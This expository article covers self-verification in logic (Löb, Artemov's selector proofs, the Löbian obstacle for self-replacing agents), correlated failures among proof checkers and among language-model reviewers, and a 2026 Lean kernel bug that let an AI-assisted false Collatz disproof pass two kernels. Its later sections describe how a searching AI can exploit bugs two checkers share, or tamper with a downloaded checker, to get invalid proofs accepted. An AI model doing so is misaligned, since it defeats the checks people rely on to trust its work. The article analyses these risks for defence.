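Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), Löb's theorem implies that T proves 0 = 1.

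Even without these theorems, a theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence that it is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so the likelihood ratio of consistency to inconsistency cannot be higher than 1. Gödel's theorem reduces the ratio to zero, because no consistent theory within its scope proves its own consistency. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would therefore show that PA is inconsistent.

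### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's theorem but argues in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that PA can prove its own consistency in the sense that David Hilbert set out to prove it in the 1920s. He argues that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than Hilbert's version.

His argument starts from a weakness in PA's axioms, which do not single out the ordinary numbers. Some structures satisfy every axiom but also contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), one such structure has an extra element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". That element does not code a real proof, because real proofs are finite and have ordinary numbers as codes. Con(PA) rules out such elements as well as real proofs of 0 = 1, whereas Hilbert cared only about the real proofs.

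Artemov therefore replaces Con(PA) with a *consistency schema*, an infinite series of sentences:

0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

2 does not code a proof of 0 = 1.

And so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each of these by calculation. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, regards this as too little, because somebody also has to show by means of PA that a proof exists in every case. He asks for a *selector proof*, which is a pair:

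- The *selector* is a program s that takes a number n and outputs a PA proof of the nth sentence in the series.
- The *verifier* is a single PA proof that s succeeds for every n.

Artemov says that mathematicians use such proofs all the time. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, a textbook gives a formula for the coefficients of the product. For each pair of polynomials, the formula gives a separate equation that PA can prove.

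The obvious proof that PA is consistent follows the same pattern as Harrison's proofs for HOL. Everything that PA derives is true, and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot carry out this argument, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski it cannot define truth for all its own sentences. It can, however, define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity n, by a formula called Trₙ. For every sentence φ up to that level, PA proves that Trₙ holds of φ exactly when φ. Given a derivation D, the selector works as follows:

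1. It reads D and calculates a level n that covers every formula in D.
2. It builds a PA proof that Trₙ holds of every formula in D.
3. It builds a PA proof that Trₙ does not hold of 0 = 1.
4. It concludes that 0 = 1 does not occur in D.

All these steps are mechanical, and PA proves that they always work. The verifier thus establishes "for every x, s(x) is a proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Con(PA) is the same sentence without "s(x) is a proof that". Deriving Con(PA) from the longer sentence within PA would require a reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove that principle.

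The same gap occurs in mathematics unrelated to consistency. A Goodstein sequence starts from a number written in powers of 2, such as 4 = 2². Each step raises the base by one and then subtracts 1, so the next values are 3³ − 1 = 26, 41, 60 and 83. These values grow for an enormously long time, but every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. PA does not prove this general fact. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) lists it among the statements that PA can prove by a selector, which constructs a separate proof for each starting number.

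In all these cases, no finite set of axioms is enough for all the selector's proofs. An ordinary proof of "for every x, F(x)" uses finitely many axioms, and F(0), F(1), F(2) and the rest all follow from those. In the consistency proof, a more complex derivation D needs a higher truth level, which needs further induction axioms. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof *compact* if some finite part of PA contains all the proofs that the selector outputs. He claims that Gödel's theorem rules out only compact proofs of consistency.

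Gadsby proved the main step. PA proves that each finite part of itself is reliable. So if all the selector's proofs lie in one finite part, PA can infer "for every x, F(x)" from "each F(x) has a proof there". A compact proof of the consistency schema would therefore let PA prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The converse also holds. If PA proves "for every x, F(x)", then the series has a compact selector proof. So Gödel's theorem does rule out compact proofs of consistency, but this is equivalent to saying that it rules out proofs of Con(PA). The new result is that a different kind of proof exists, and its value needs a separate argument.

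### What a selector proof is worth

Artemov himself describes a rigged selector that also meets the formal definition. Given x, it tests whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector outputs that proof of 0 = 1 followed by a short derivation of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", since everything follows from a contradiction. PA easily proves that the selector always outputs a valid PA proof of the required sentence. But if x did code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector would output a proof of the false claim that it did not.

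Nik Weaver used the same trick in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), years before Artemov's first preprint of 2019. The paper shows that any system S that includes PA can prove the statement "for each number n, S can prove that n does not code a contradiction". Contrary to Artemov, Weaver concluded that knowing S proves every instance is not enough for S to reach the general statement, since S still doesn't prove its own consistency.

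Artemov excludes the rigged selector by requiring a *contentual* proof, an informal mathematical argument for why no derivation contains 0 = 1. The formal pair is then used only to check that this argument uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that the traditional view also relies on an informal judgement. John Barkley Rosser constructed a consistency sentence that PA proves, but logicians set it aside because it doesn't express consistency in the intended way.

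That comparison is fair, but preferring Con(PA) to Rosser's sentence requires understanding the two sentences, whereas accepting the contentual proof requires believing that PA's axioms are true. Anyone who believes that already has a reason to think PA consistent.

Artemov shows that every theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA has a selector proof of its own consistency. This includes inconsistent theories, such as PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. Given the derivation that consists only of this axiom, the truth-based selector outputs a proof that first derives that Trₙ holds of 0 = 1, since 0 = 1 is an axiom, and also that it does not. From this contradiction, the proof concludes that 0 = 1 does not occur in the derivation. The proof is valid in the inconsistent theory, and PA can verify that the selector always outputs a valid proof. The table assumes that PA's own axioms are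 true.

| Theory T | Is T consistent? | Does T prove Con(T)? | Does T have a selector proof of its consistency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Yes | No | Yes |
| PA with the axiom "PA is consistent" | Yes | No | Yes |
| PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" | Yes, but it proves a falsehood | No, it proves the opposite | Yes |
| PA with the axiom 0 = 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Since the last column is the same for every theory, the formal pair has a likelihood ratio of 1. Artemov would answer that the contentual proof fails for the last theory because one of that theory's axioms is false. That is right, but a reader learns that the axiom is false by looking at it, not from the selector or the verifier. Artemov nearly grants this when he writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much people already trust T.

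Gadsby's results point the same way. For statements that a program can check case by case, he proves that T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves

Con(T) → Con(W).

If W is T itself, this becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which every theory proves. Judged only by what it implies, a theory's selector proof of its own consistency therefore amounts to the statement that the theory is consistent if it is consistent. Gadsby notes that selectors obtained through this equivalence need not be contentual in Artemov's sense, so a defender can still say that a particular selector explains more than the equivalence does.

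The equivalence also explains a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire found independently in 2019. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), the theory that adds Con(PA) as an axiom. By Gadsby's result, such a proof would mean that PA proves

Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA)).

PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem. Gadsby also shows that adding a second layer, in which one selector proves another's output correct, does not help. Selector proofs are still useful for comparing theories. Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used one to show that certain extensions of PA are consistent if PA is.

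Nobody disputes the theorem that PA verifies Artemov's selector, but whether this counts as PA proving its own consistency is a disputed question of interpretation. Gadsby declines to take a side. Grobner, who extends the construction to ZF set theory, distinguishes a single procedure that handles every derivation from a single sentence that covers them all, and writes that Gödel's theorem forbids only the second. Neither is wholly independent, since Gadsby was a doctoral student at Artemov's institution and Grobner thanks Artemov for comments. Weaver had no stake in the matter, and his earlier result weighs against the claim that PA proves its own consistency.

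### A machine that builds its successor

The difference between every instance and the general statement matters in practice for a machine that acts only on proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised the problem in 2013, and Weaver retells several of their cases. Suppose a machine reasons in a system S and may perform some action only after it has verified a sentence A. To save time, it builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine has now established □A, the statement that S proves A. To conclude A, it also needs □A → A, but by Löb's theorem S proves that only if it proves A. The machine therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

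The designers can solve this simple case by allowing the machine to act on "S proves A" as well as on A. Weaver shows that this new rule is not enough. The machine might prove that for every n, S proves A(n), when its permission requires "for every n, A(n)". Or it might prove "A is true or S proves A" without being able to tell which. The designers also cannot have the machine ignore the words "S proves". For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the words "PA proves", this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

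The problem becomes more serious when the machine builds a replacement for itself. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyse an agent that has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests other actions, and the agent takes an action a only if the component supplies a proof, in a theory T, that a is at least as good as the default, written good(a). The agent is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and theory.

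By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that whenever the successor departs from its default with an action a,

□good(a).

To justify building the successor, the agent has to prove that these actions really are good, so it needs

□good(a) → good(a)

for every action a that the successor might take. But by Löb's theorem, T proves this for every a only if T already proves good(a) for every a. T would then have to prove that no possible action is worse than the default, including actions that plainly are. So the agent can't approve a successor that uses exactly its own standards of proof, even when the successor is an unchanged copy. This is the *Löbian obstacle*.

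Artemov's result does not remove this barrier, although he claims that it removes "a long-standing perceived logical barrier" to AI systems that verify themselves. PA has always been able to confirm any particular proof, since for each specific proof m of a sentence φ it proves "if m is a proof of φ, then φ". The agent can likewise check each of its successor's proofs once it has them. But it has to decide before those proofs exist, so it needs one general statement that covers all of them.

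Gödel's theorem implies that adding that statement to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what goes wrong, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't mind when. At each step it can press the button or leave the same choice to an identical agent at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so the button gets pressed either way and waiting is fine. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

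An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects the agent in this case, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another by this argument. The designers could start with a higher n, but the number of replacements would still be limited.

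Fallenstein and Soares also report an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves only truths. Each theory also proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only for statements of a restricted form. An example is "at every time t, the system has not yet destroyed the world", which a program could check separately for each t. This allows an unlimited series of replacements, but the agent can't use it for goals that don't fit the form, such as "someone will eventually press the button", which no check at any one time could refute.

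A third approach keeps the logic unchanged but assumes more about sets. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, the prover behind CakeML. They prove theorems in an outer logic and study an inner copy of it. Like Harrison, they assume that a large enough set exists, in this case an inaccessible cardinal, and use it to build a model of the inner logic. If the inner logic proves P, then P is true in the model. Their software then proves that P has the same meaning inside the model and outside it, so P holds in the outer logic.

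The outer logic assumes an inaccessible cardinal. If the inner logic assumed one too, the outer logic would need a second, larger one. This is Gödel's theorem in another form, since the outer logic always has to assume more than the inner one.

Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method to systems that replace themselves. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. One use of reflection is enough if no update can alter the mechanism that checks updates, because the designers verify that mechanism once. If updates can change it, each new version needs its own guarantee about the versions after it.

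They handle this by counting updates. A version is safe for t updates if it and everything it allows over the next t updates leave the file alone. The current version installs a candidate only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, the candidate is safe for t updates. To show that the current version is safe for t + 1 updates, the outer logic assumes t + 1 nested cardinals and uses one of them to conclude that what was proved about the candidate is true. Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover, so the remaining cardinals always match the remaining updates. The argument works for every t, so nobody has to choose a number in advance.

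Someone has to assume that such nests exist for every t. The existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, which is larger still, would guarantee this. Set theorists assume quite often that Mahlo cardinals exist, but no theory that the update mechanism relies on can prove it, so a user of the system would have to accept it as an outside assumption.

Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds a new predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. His system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and so is its own consistency. An agent with permission to act on assertible sentences could therefore trust its assistant and itself. To prevent a contradiction, Weaver does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, and he leaves out the step from "A is assertible" to A. So the agent may act as if A were true but can't conclude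 that it is.

Probabilities offer a looser kind of trust than proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a theory called *logical induction*. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them over time. Its defining requirement is that, if the probabilities were market prices, no efficient trading program could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

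Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor's current probabilities eventually agree with its later ones in roughly this sense: on the condition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.9, it already gives the sentence at least about 0.9. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the inductor uses its later probabilities as a good guide without assuming that they are correct. For any given length, an inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA) also comes to assign a probability near 1 to the statement that no proof shorter than that length derives a contradiction from PA. Its probability for Con(PA), the statement that PA has no contradiction at all, settles somewhere between 0 and 1.

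These guarantees hold only in the long run and set no useful bound on how wrong the system may be on a given day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Using probabilities does not alone prevent the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and others, was subject to almost the same paradox.

One objection is that trust doesn't require proof. People rely on compilers that nobody has proved correct, and an agent could accept a successor because it passed thorough tests. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect agents to want proofs about source code when they need very high confidence. They also point out that the button argument doesn't depend on proofs, since any agent that trusts its successors'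 reasoning enough, on whatever grounds, can justify waiting. The remedy is to limit that trust. A deadline would be enough, because the last agent before it has no successor to rely on.

### Whether the theorems rule out a lasting safety certificate

Some people conclude from these results that nobody can ever certify once and for all that a general AI system is safe. They usually combine Gödel's and Löb's theorems with a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

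Suppose a program is safe if it never outputs the word "launch", and an algorithm can decide whether any given program is safe. For any program p that outputs nothing, we can write a program q that runs p and then outputs "launch" if p finishes. Then q is safe exactly when p never finishes, so the algorithm could decide whether p finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide safety for every program either.

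The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a one-line proof can show that a program that only prints "hello" is safe. CompCert's theorem covers every program that the compiler accepts, although no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Proof-carrying code avoids the problem because its checker may reject a safe program that comes without a valid proof. Developers then write programs that they can prove safe, so the checker does not have to decide whether arbitrary programs are safe.

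Gödel's theorem shows that some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given theory T. Consider a program that searches through all the proofs in T and outputs "launch" if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the program searches forever and is safe. But T cannot prove that the program is safe, because that would amount to proving Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. A stronger theory that includes Con(T) as an axiom proves it at once, but that proof certifies the program only for people who accept the axiom.

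An AI system that acts on whatever its theory proves is in a similar position, because its safety depends on whether the theory is right. Such a system cannot produce a complete guarantee for itself and all its successors using only the theory it relies on. A lasting guarantee may still be possible, however. Fallenstein and Kumar's scheme covers any finite number of updates, given an assumption that people outside the system can examine and accept or reject.

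None of these theorems addresses the larger difficulty for general AI, which is defining safety precisely. In the operating system example, safety means that a certain file stays unchanged, which is easy to specify. Fallenstein and Soares assume that their agent has an exact definition, written in the language of set theory, of how good each outcome is. Nobody has such a definition for a system that acts in the ordinary world, and without one there is no safety theorem to prove, however strong the logic.

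## When a second checker is independent

People who don't trust a system's check of itself usually add a second checker. A Lean user, for example, can run a proof through the official kernel and then through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The second check is useful to the extent that the two kernels make different mistakes.

### How often two checkers fail together

Suppose two checkers each accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs. They are independent if one checker accepting an invalid proof doesn't change the chance that the other accepts it too. In that case, both accept 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of the invalid proofs, or one in a million. But if each checker also accepts half of the invalid proofs that the other accepts, both accept 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

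In general,

P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts),

where every probability is for invalid proofs. Testing B on its own gives B's error rate but not the last factor. To estimate that factor, someone has to test B on invalid proofs that A accepts. These are hard to collect, because anyone who finds one will normally get A fixed.

For each case, the table shows how many times likelier a valid proof is to be accepted than an invalid one. This likelihood ratio measures how much evidence acceptance provides that a proof is valid.

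| Checkers that accept the proof | Invalid proofs that get through | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two, with half their misses in common | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Two copies of the same checker | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding checkers with the same weakness doesn't help. If one checker misses one invalid proof in 2,000, ten like it will miss the same proof.

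Checkers can share misses even when nobody has copied anything, because some proofs are harder to check than others. Eckhardt and Lee gave a mathematical account of this in 1985, for programs in general. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

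P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that one invalid proof in 100 is subtle, and that a new checker has a one in ten chance of accepting each subtle one and never accepts the others. Each checker accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If their errors were independent, two checkers would both accept one in 1,000,000. Instead, they both accept 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

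### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers proposed writing several versions of a safety-critical program and letting the versions vote. The most optimistic estimates of the benefit came from multiplying the versions' failure rates, which assumes that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, giving 241 yes-or-no results for every input. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

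Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

Several programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Other programs had unrelated faults that affected the same unusual inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's account predicts. The extra versions were still useful, since most failures involved only one program. The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to other software.

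Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated C compilers produce the same wrong output. But a miscompiled program can print any of billions of checksums, so two compilers can both be wrong and still disagree. Two proof checkers that are both wrong about a proof always agree, because they can output only yes or no.

Rewriting a program in another language can preserve its mistakes. Runtime Verification, a software company, compared C code from an operating system kernel with a Rust version. The two versions agreed on a value that was wrong.

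Proof checkers also share the theorem statement, so a second checker offers no protection if that statement is wrong. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considers a wrong statement the most important remaining concern.

### Searching for a proof that both accept

The figure of one in a million applies to invalid proofs that people produce by accident, not to those found by someone searching for an invalid proof that both checkers will accept.

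Suppose a false statement has a billion possible invalid proofs, and two independent checkers both accept the same 1,000 of them, or one in a million. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit on one of the 1,000. A program that generates candidates at random will find one after about a million attempts, and a searcher who knows of a bug in each checker may need only a few. When someone is searching, the risk depends on whether such a proof exists and how much work it takes to find, and the checkers' error rates are a poor guide to either.

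An AI system that tries many approaches until the checkers accept one is also searching for faults the checkers share, even if nobody intends it to.

Lean's kernels are public, so someone searching for a flawed proof that they all accept can try each candidate on every kernel before showing it to anyone. Diverse double-compiling is less exposed to this kind of search, because the defender can choose the second compiler late and keep it secret.

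### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. It has been open for almost a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, whose work on CakeML and HOL Light's kernel is discussed above, published an apparent disproof written with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked for later completion, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

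The disproof was invalid. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, according to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix one hour after he reported it.

The bug was in how the kernel handles *nested* type definitions, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. A tree, for instance, can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition by replacing the list type with an auxiliary type. If the replaced type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked what the definition had supplied for it. Lean's front end, which processes the code users normally write, would have caught the error, but the disproof bypassed it by using a program to send the definition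 directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one part of a compound object, nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type. The disproof placed a faulty expression of this kind where the official kernel did not check. The old version of nanoda did check there, but accepted the expression because of the bug.

A proof could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel and a different bug in an external checker at the same time, according to the notes for version 4.32.2, which fixed the kernel's bug (Lean, 2026). The kernel left a position unchecked, and that position could hold anything, including an expression that another checker wrongly accepts. Comparing the kernels' known bugs would have wrongly suggested that they were independent, because they had none in common.

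Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the kernel, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. Neither explanation has been confirmed. If the model had read the report, users could protect themselves by updating promptly, but if it found the nanoda bug unaided, an up-to-date checker may have other bugs that a model can find.

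Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel. It was written by a different person in a different language, but Carneiro had ported its handling of these definitions from the official kernel. An attacker would have needed only one bug to get past both the official kernel and Lean4Lean, whereas getting past the official kernel and Nanoda required two.

The Lean developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date. That is reasonable, since fixing either bug would have stopped this proof. But the protection then depends on how quickly users update, and anyone who installed nanoda and never updated it had a second checker with publicly known bugs.

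### More bugs in the same summer

Six days before fixing the Collatz bug, Lean's developers fixed a different one, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026, notes for version 4.32.1). It was less serious, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Unlike the Collatz bug, it did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

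The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including these two, and one possible further case (Lean, 2026). Two of the five also affected comparator when it was run without an external checker such as nanoda. Several other changes made the kernel stricter without fixing a known soundness bug. Later release notes describe more restrictions on nested definitions, including on arguments that the kernel drops from the auxiliary type.

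In the Collatz case, the official kernel mishandled nested types, and nanoda mishandled built-in projections, which extract parts of objects. Both features were among the Lean 4 additions that *Lean4Lean* had already connected with soundness bugs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which programs fail together where the task is hard.

### Fewer things in the kernel

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz case. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. He says he isn't writing to gloat, and notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

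In Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, the kernel has no special rules for types such as trees. A program outside the kernel constructs each new type from simpler ones and proves its properties, and the kernel checks each step. If that program omits a check on a parameter, one of its proofs should fail, and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem. In Lean, the kernel itself handles the definition, so a similar oversight can make it accept a proof of False.

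In a Hacker News discussion of Paulson's post, one reader said Lean and Rocq accept this risk because their users want proofs to contain programs they can run, which requires the kernel to evaluate recursive functions and check that they end. Another objected that some part of every proof assistant has to do this work, whether or not people call that part a kernel. That is true, but Paulson's point is to keep the work out of the one part that can accept a false theorem.

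A proof system can have both a small kernel and a second checker, as HOL Light's exports to Isabelle show. The small kernel leaves fewer bugs for a searcher to exploit, and with a second checker the searcher must find two bugs instead of one.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers have also encouraged people to write more kernels. In slides from June 2026, before the Collatz case, Lean (2026) argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In July the kernels agreed, so comparing them did not expose the bug. After the fix, the organisation behind Lean promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

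The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site from Lean, runs rival kernels on the same tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, two of them versions of the official kernel. The others were written in languages as varied as Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX, a typesetting language. The tests included 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean rejected all of them, as did 12 other entries. The fastest entry checked Lean's mathematical library in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, so a second check need not add much computing time.

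Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, making 29 such mistakes in all. Five tests of nested types accounted for 16 of them, and six entries accepted the same invalid proof. If the nine had failed independently at their average rate of about 3 per cent, six failures on one test would have been extremely unlikely.

This measurement is less clean than Knight and Leveson's. Judging by their names, some of the entries that failed together are variants of the same program. The tests are also not a random sample, because people add them to target features that kernels tend to get wrong.

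The number of entries in Lean Kernel Arena overstates the number of independent checks, because checkers can share code. The arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that started as a copy of nanoda and skips some comparisons to save time. A proof that passes both kernels has been checked twice by much of the same code. The test suite is also public, so developers can fix their kernels until they pass every test. A perfect score therefore shows that a kernel handles the known problems, but it is weaker evidence that the kernel will handle new ones.

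One Hacker News reader also warned that if everyone downloads the same external checker, an AI system might get a proof accepted by tampering with the download instead of looking for a bug. Two kernels with nothing in common would still both fail if the user got them from the same compromised source.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

People also use one language model to check another's answers. Even models from different companies may not be fully independent, because they learn from overlapping text, often by similar methods.

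*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

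Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. This is a problem for using one strong model to check another.

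Some of the measured agreement on wrong answers may not reflect real errors. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, two models that give the right answer are scored as making the same mistake. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, and people would probably choose them too. Neither explanation makes the second model a better check, though, and a checker especially needs to reject tempting wrong answers.

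The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. Suppose each model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent and each wrong answer is a random choice among three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3 per cent of questions. If half their errors fall on the same questions and they agree on 60 per cent of those, they give the same wrong answer to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3 per cent, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

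### When a second model counts as an outside check

Whether a second model is an independent check depends on how often it accepts the first model's wrong answers. A model's overall accuracy and the company that made it aren't enough to determine this.

Suppose the first model is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewing model accepts 95 per cent of its right answers. If the reviewer accepts only 5 per cent of the wrong ones, an accepted answer is right with probability 0.855/0.860, or about 99.4 per cent. If the reviewer accepts half of the wrong ones, because it is prone to the same mistakes, the probability is 0.855/0.905, or about 94.5 per cent, and the review has removed only about half of the risk of error.

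Researchers can test how well a reviewer model catches the first model's mistakes by collecting answers the first model got wrong, as judged by something other than either model, and counting how many the reviewer accepts. The sample has to resemble the work people will use the models for, because a reviewer that catches most mistakes in arithmetic may miss most mistakes in medical advice.

The reviewer is more likely to catch an error if it has evidence the first model lacked. It can run a program instead of reading it, or look up a cited document instead of judging whether the citation sounds plausible. Withholding the first model's reasoning until the reviewer has worked out its own answer also helps, since a persuasive mistake in that reasoning could mislead the reviewer too. These steps don't guarantee independence, but each removes one way for the two models to fail together. A model's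 preference for its own text is another reason not to use a copy of it as the reviewer.

A formal proof checker makes a better second check where the task allows one. Its kernel has no training data, so it doesn't share a language model's tendency to accept certain wrong arguments. But as the Collatz case shows, a model that searches long enough can still find bugs in the kernel, even though those bugs have little to do with the model's ordinary mistakes. The kernel then accepts the proofs that the user most needed it to reject.

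## Learning systems that state their confidence

A user with no other way to check a learning system's answer can still ask the system how likely the answer is to be right. The usefulness of that estimate depends on its calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right) and its discrimination (how well it gives right answers higher scores than wrong ones). A system can have either property without the other.

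### Calibration

Calibrated scores match the frequency of right answers. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

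Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 for the first group and |0.6 − 0.6| = 0 for the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The ECE doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. This system is overconfident, because its average confidence is 0.75 but it got only 70 of its 100 answers right. If 35 of the second 50 answers had been right, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, but the ECE would rise to 0.1, because the system would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. A tester who put all 100 answers into a single bin would miss both errors and report an ECE of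 zero. Researchers commonly use about ten bins. Some make the bins equally wide and others put the same number of answers in each, so the ECEs in different papers are not strictly comparable.

### Discrimination

A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its scores can't help a user decide which answers to check, because a score of 0.7 is just as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

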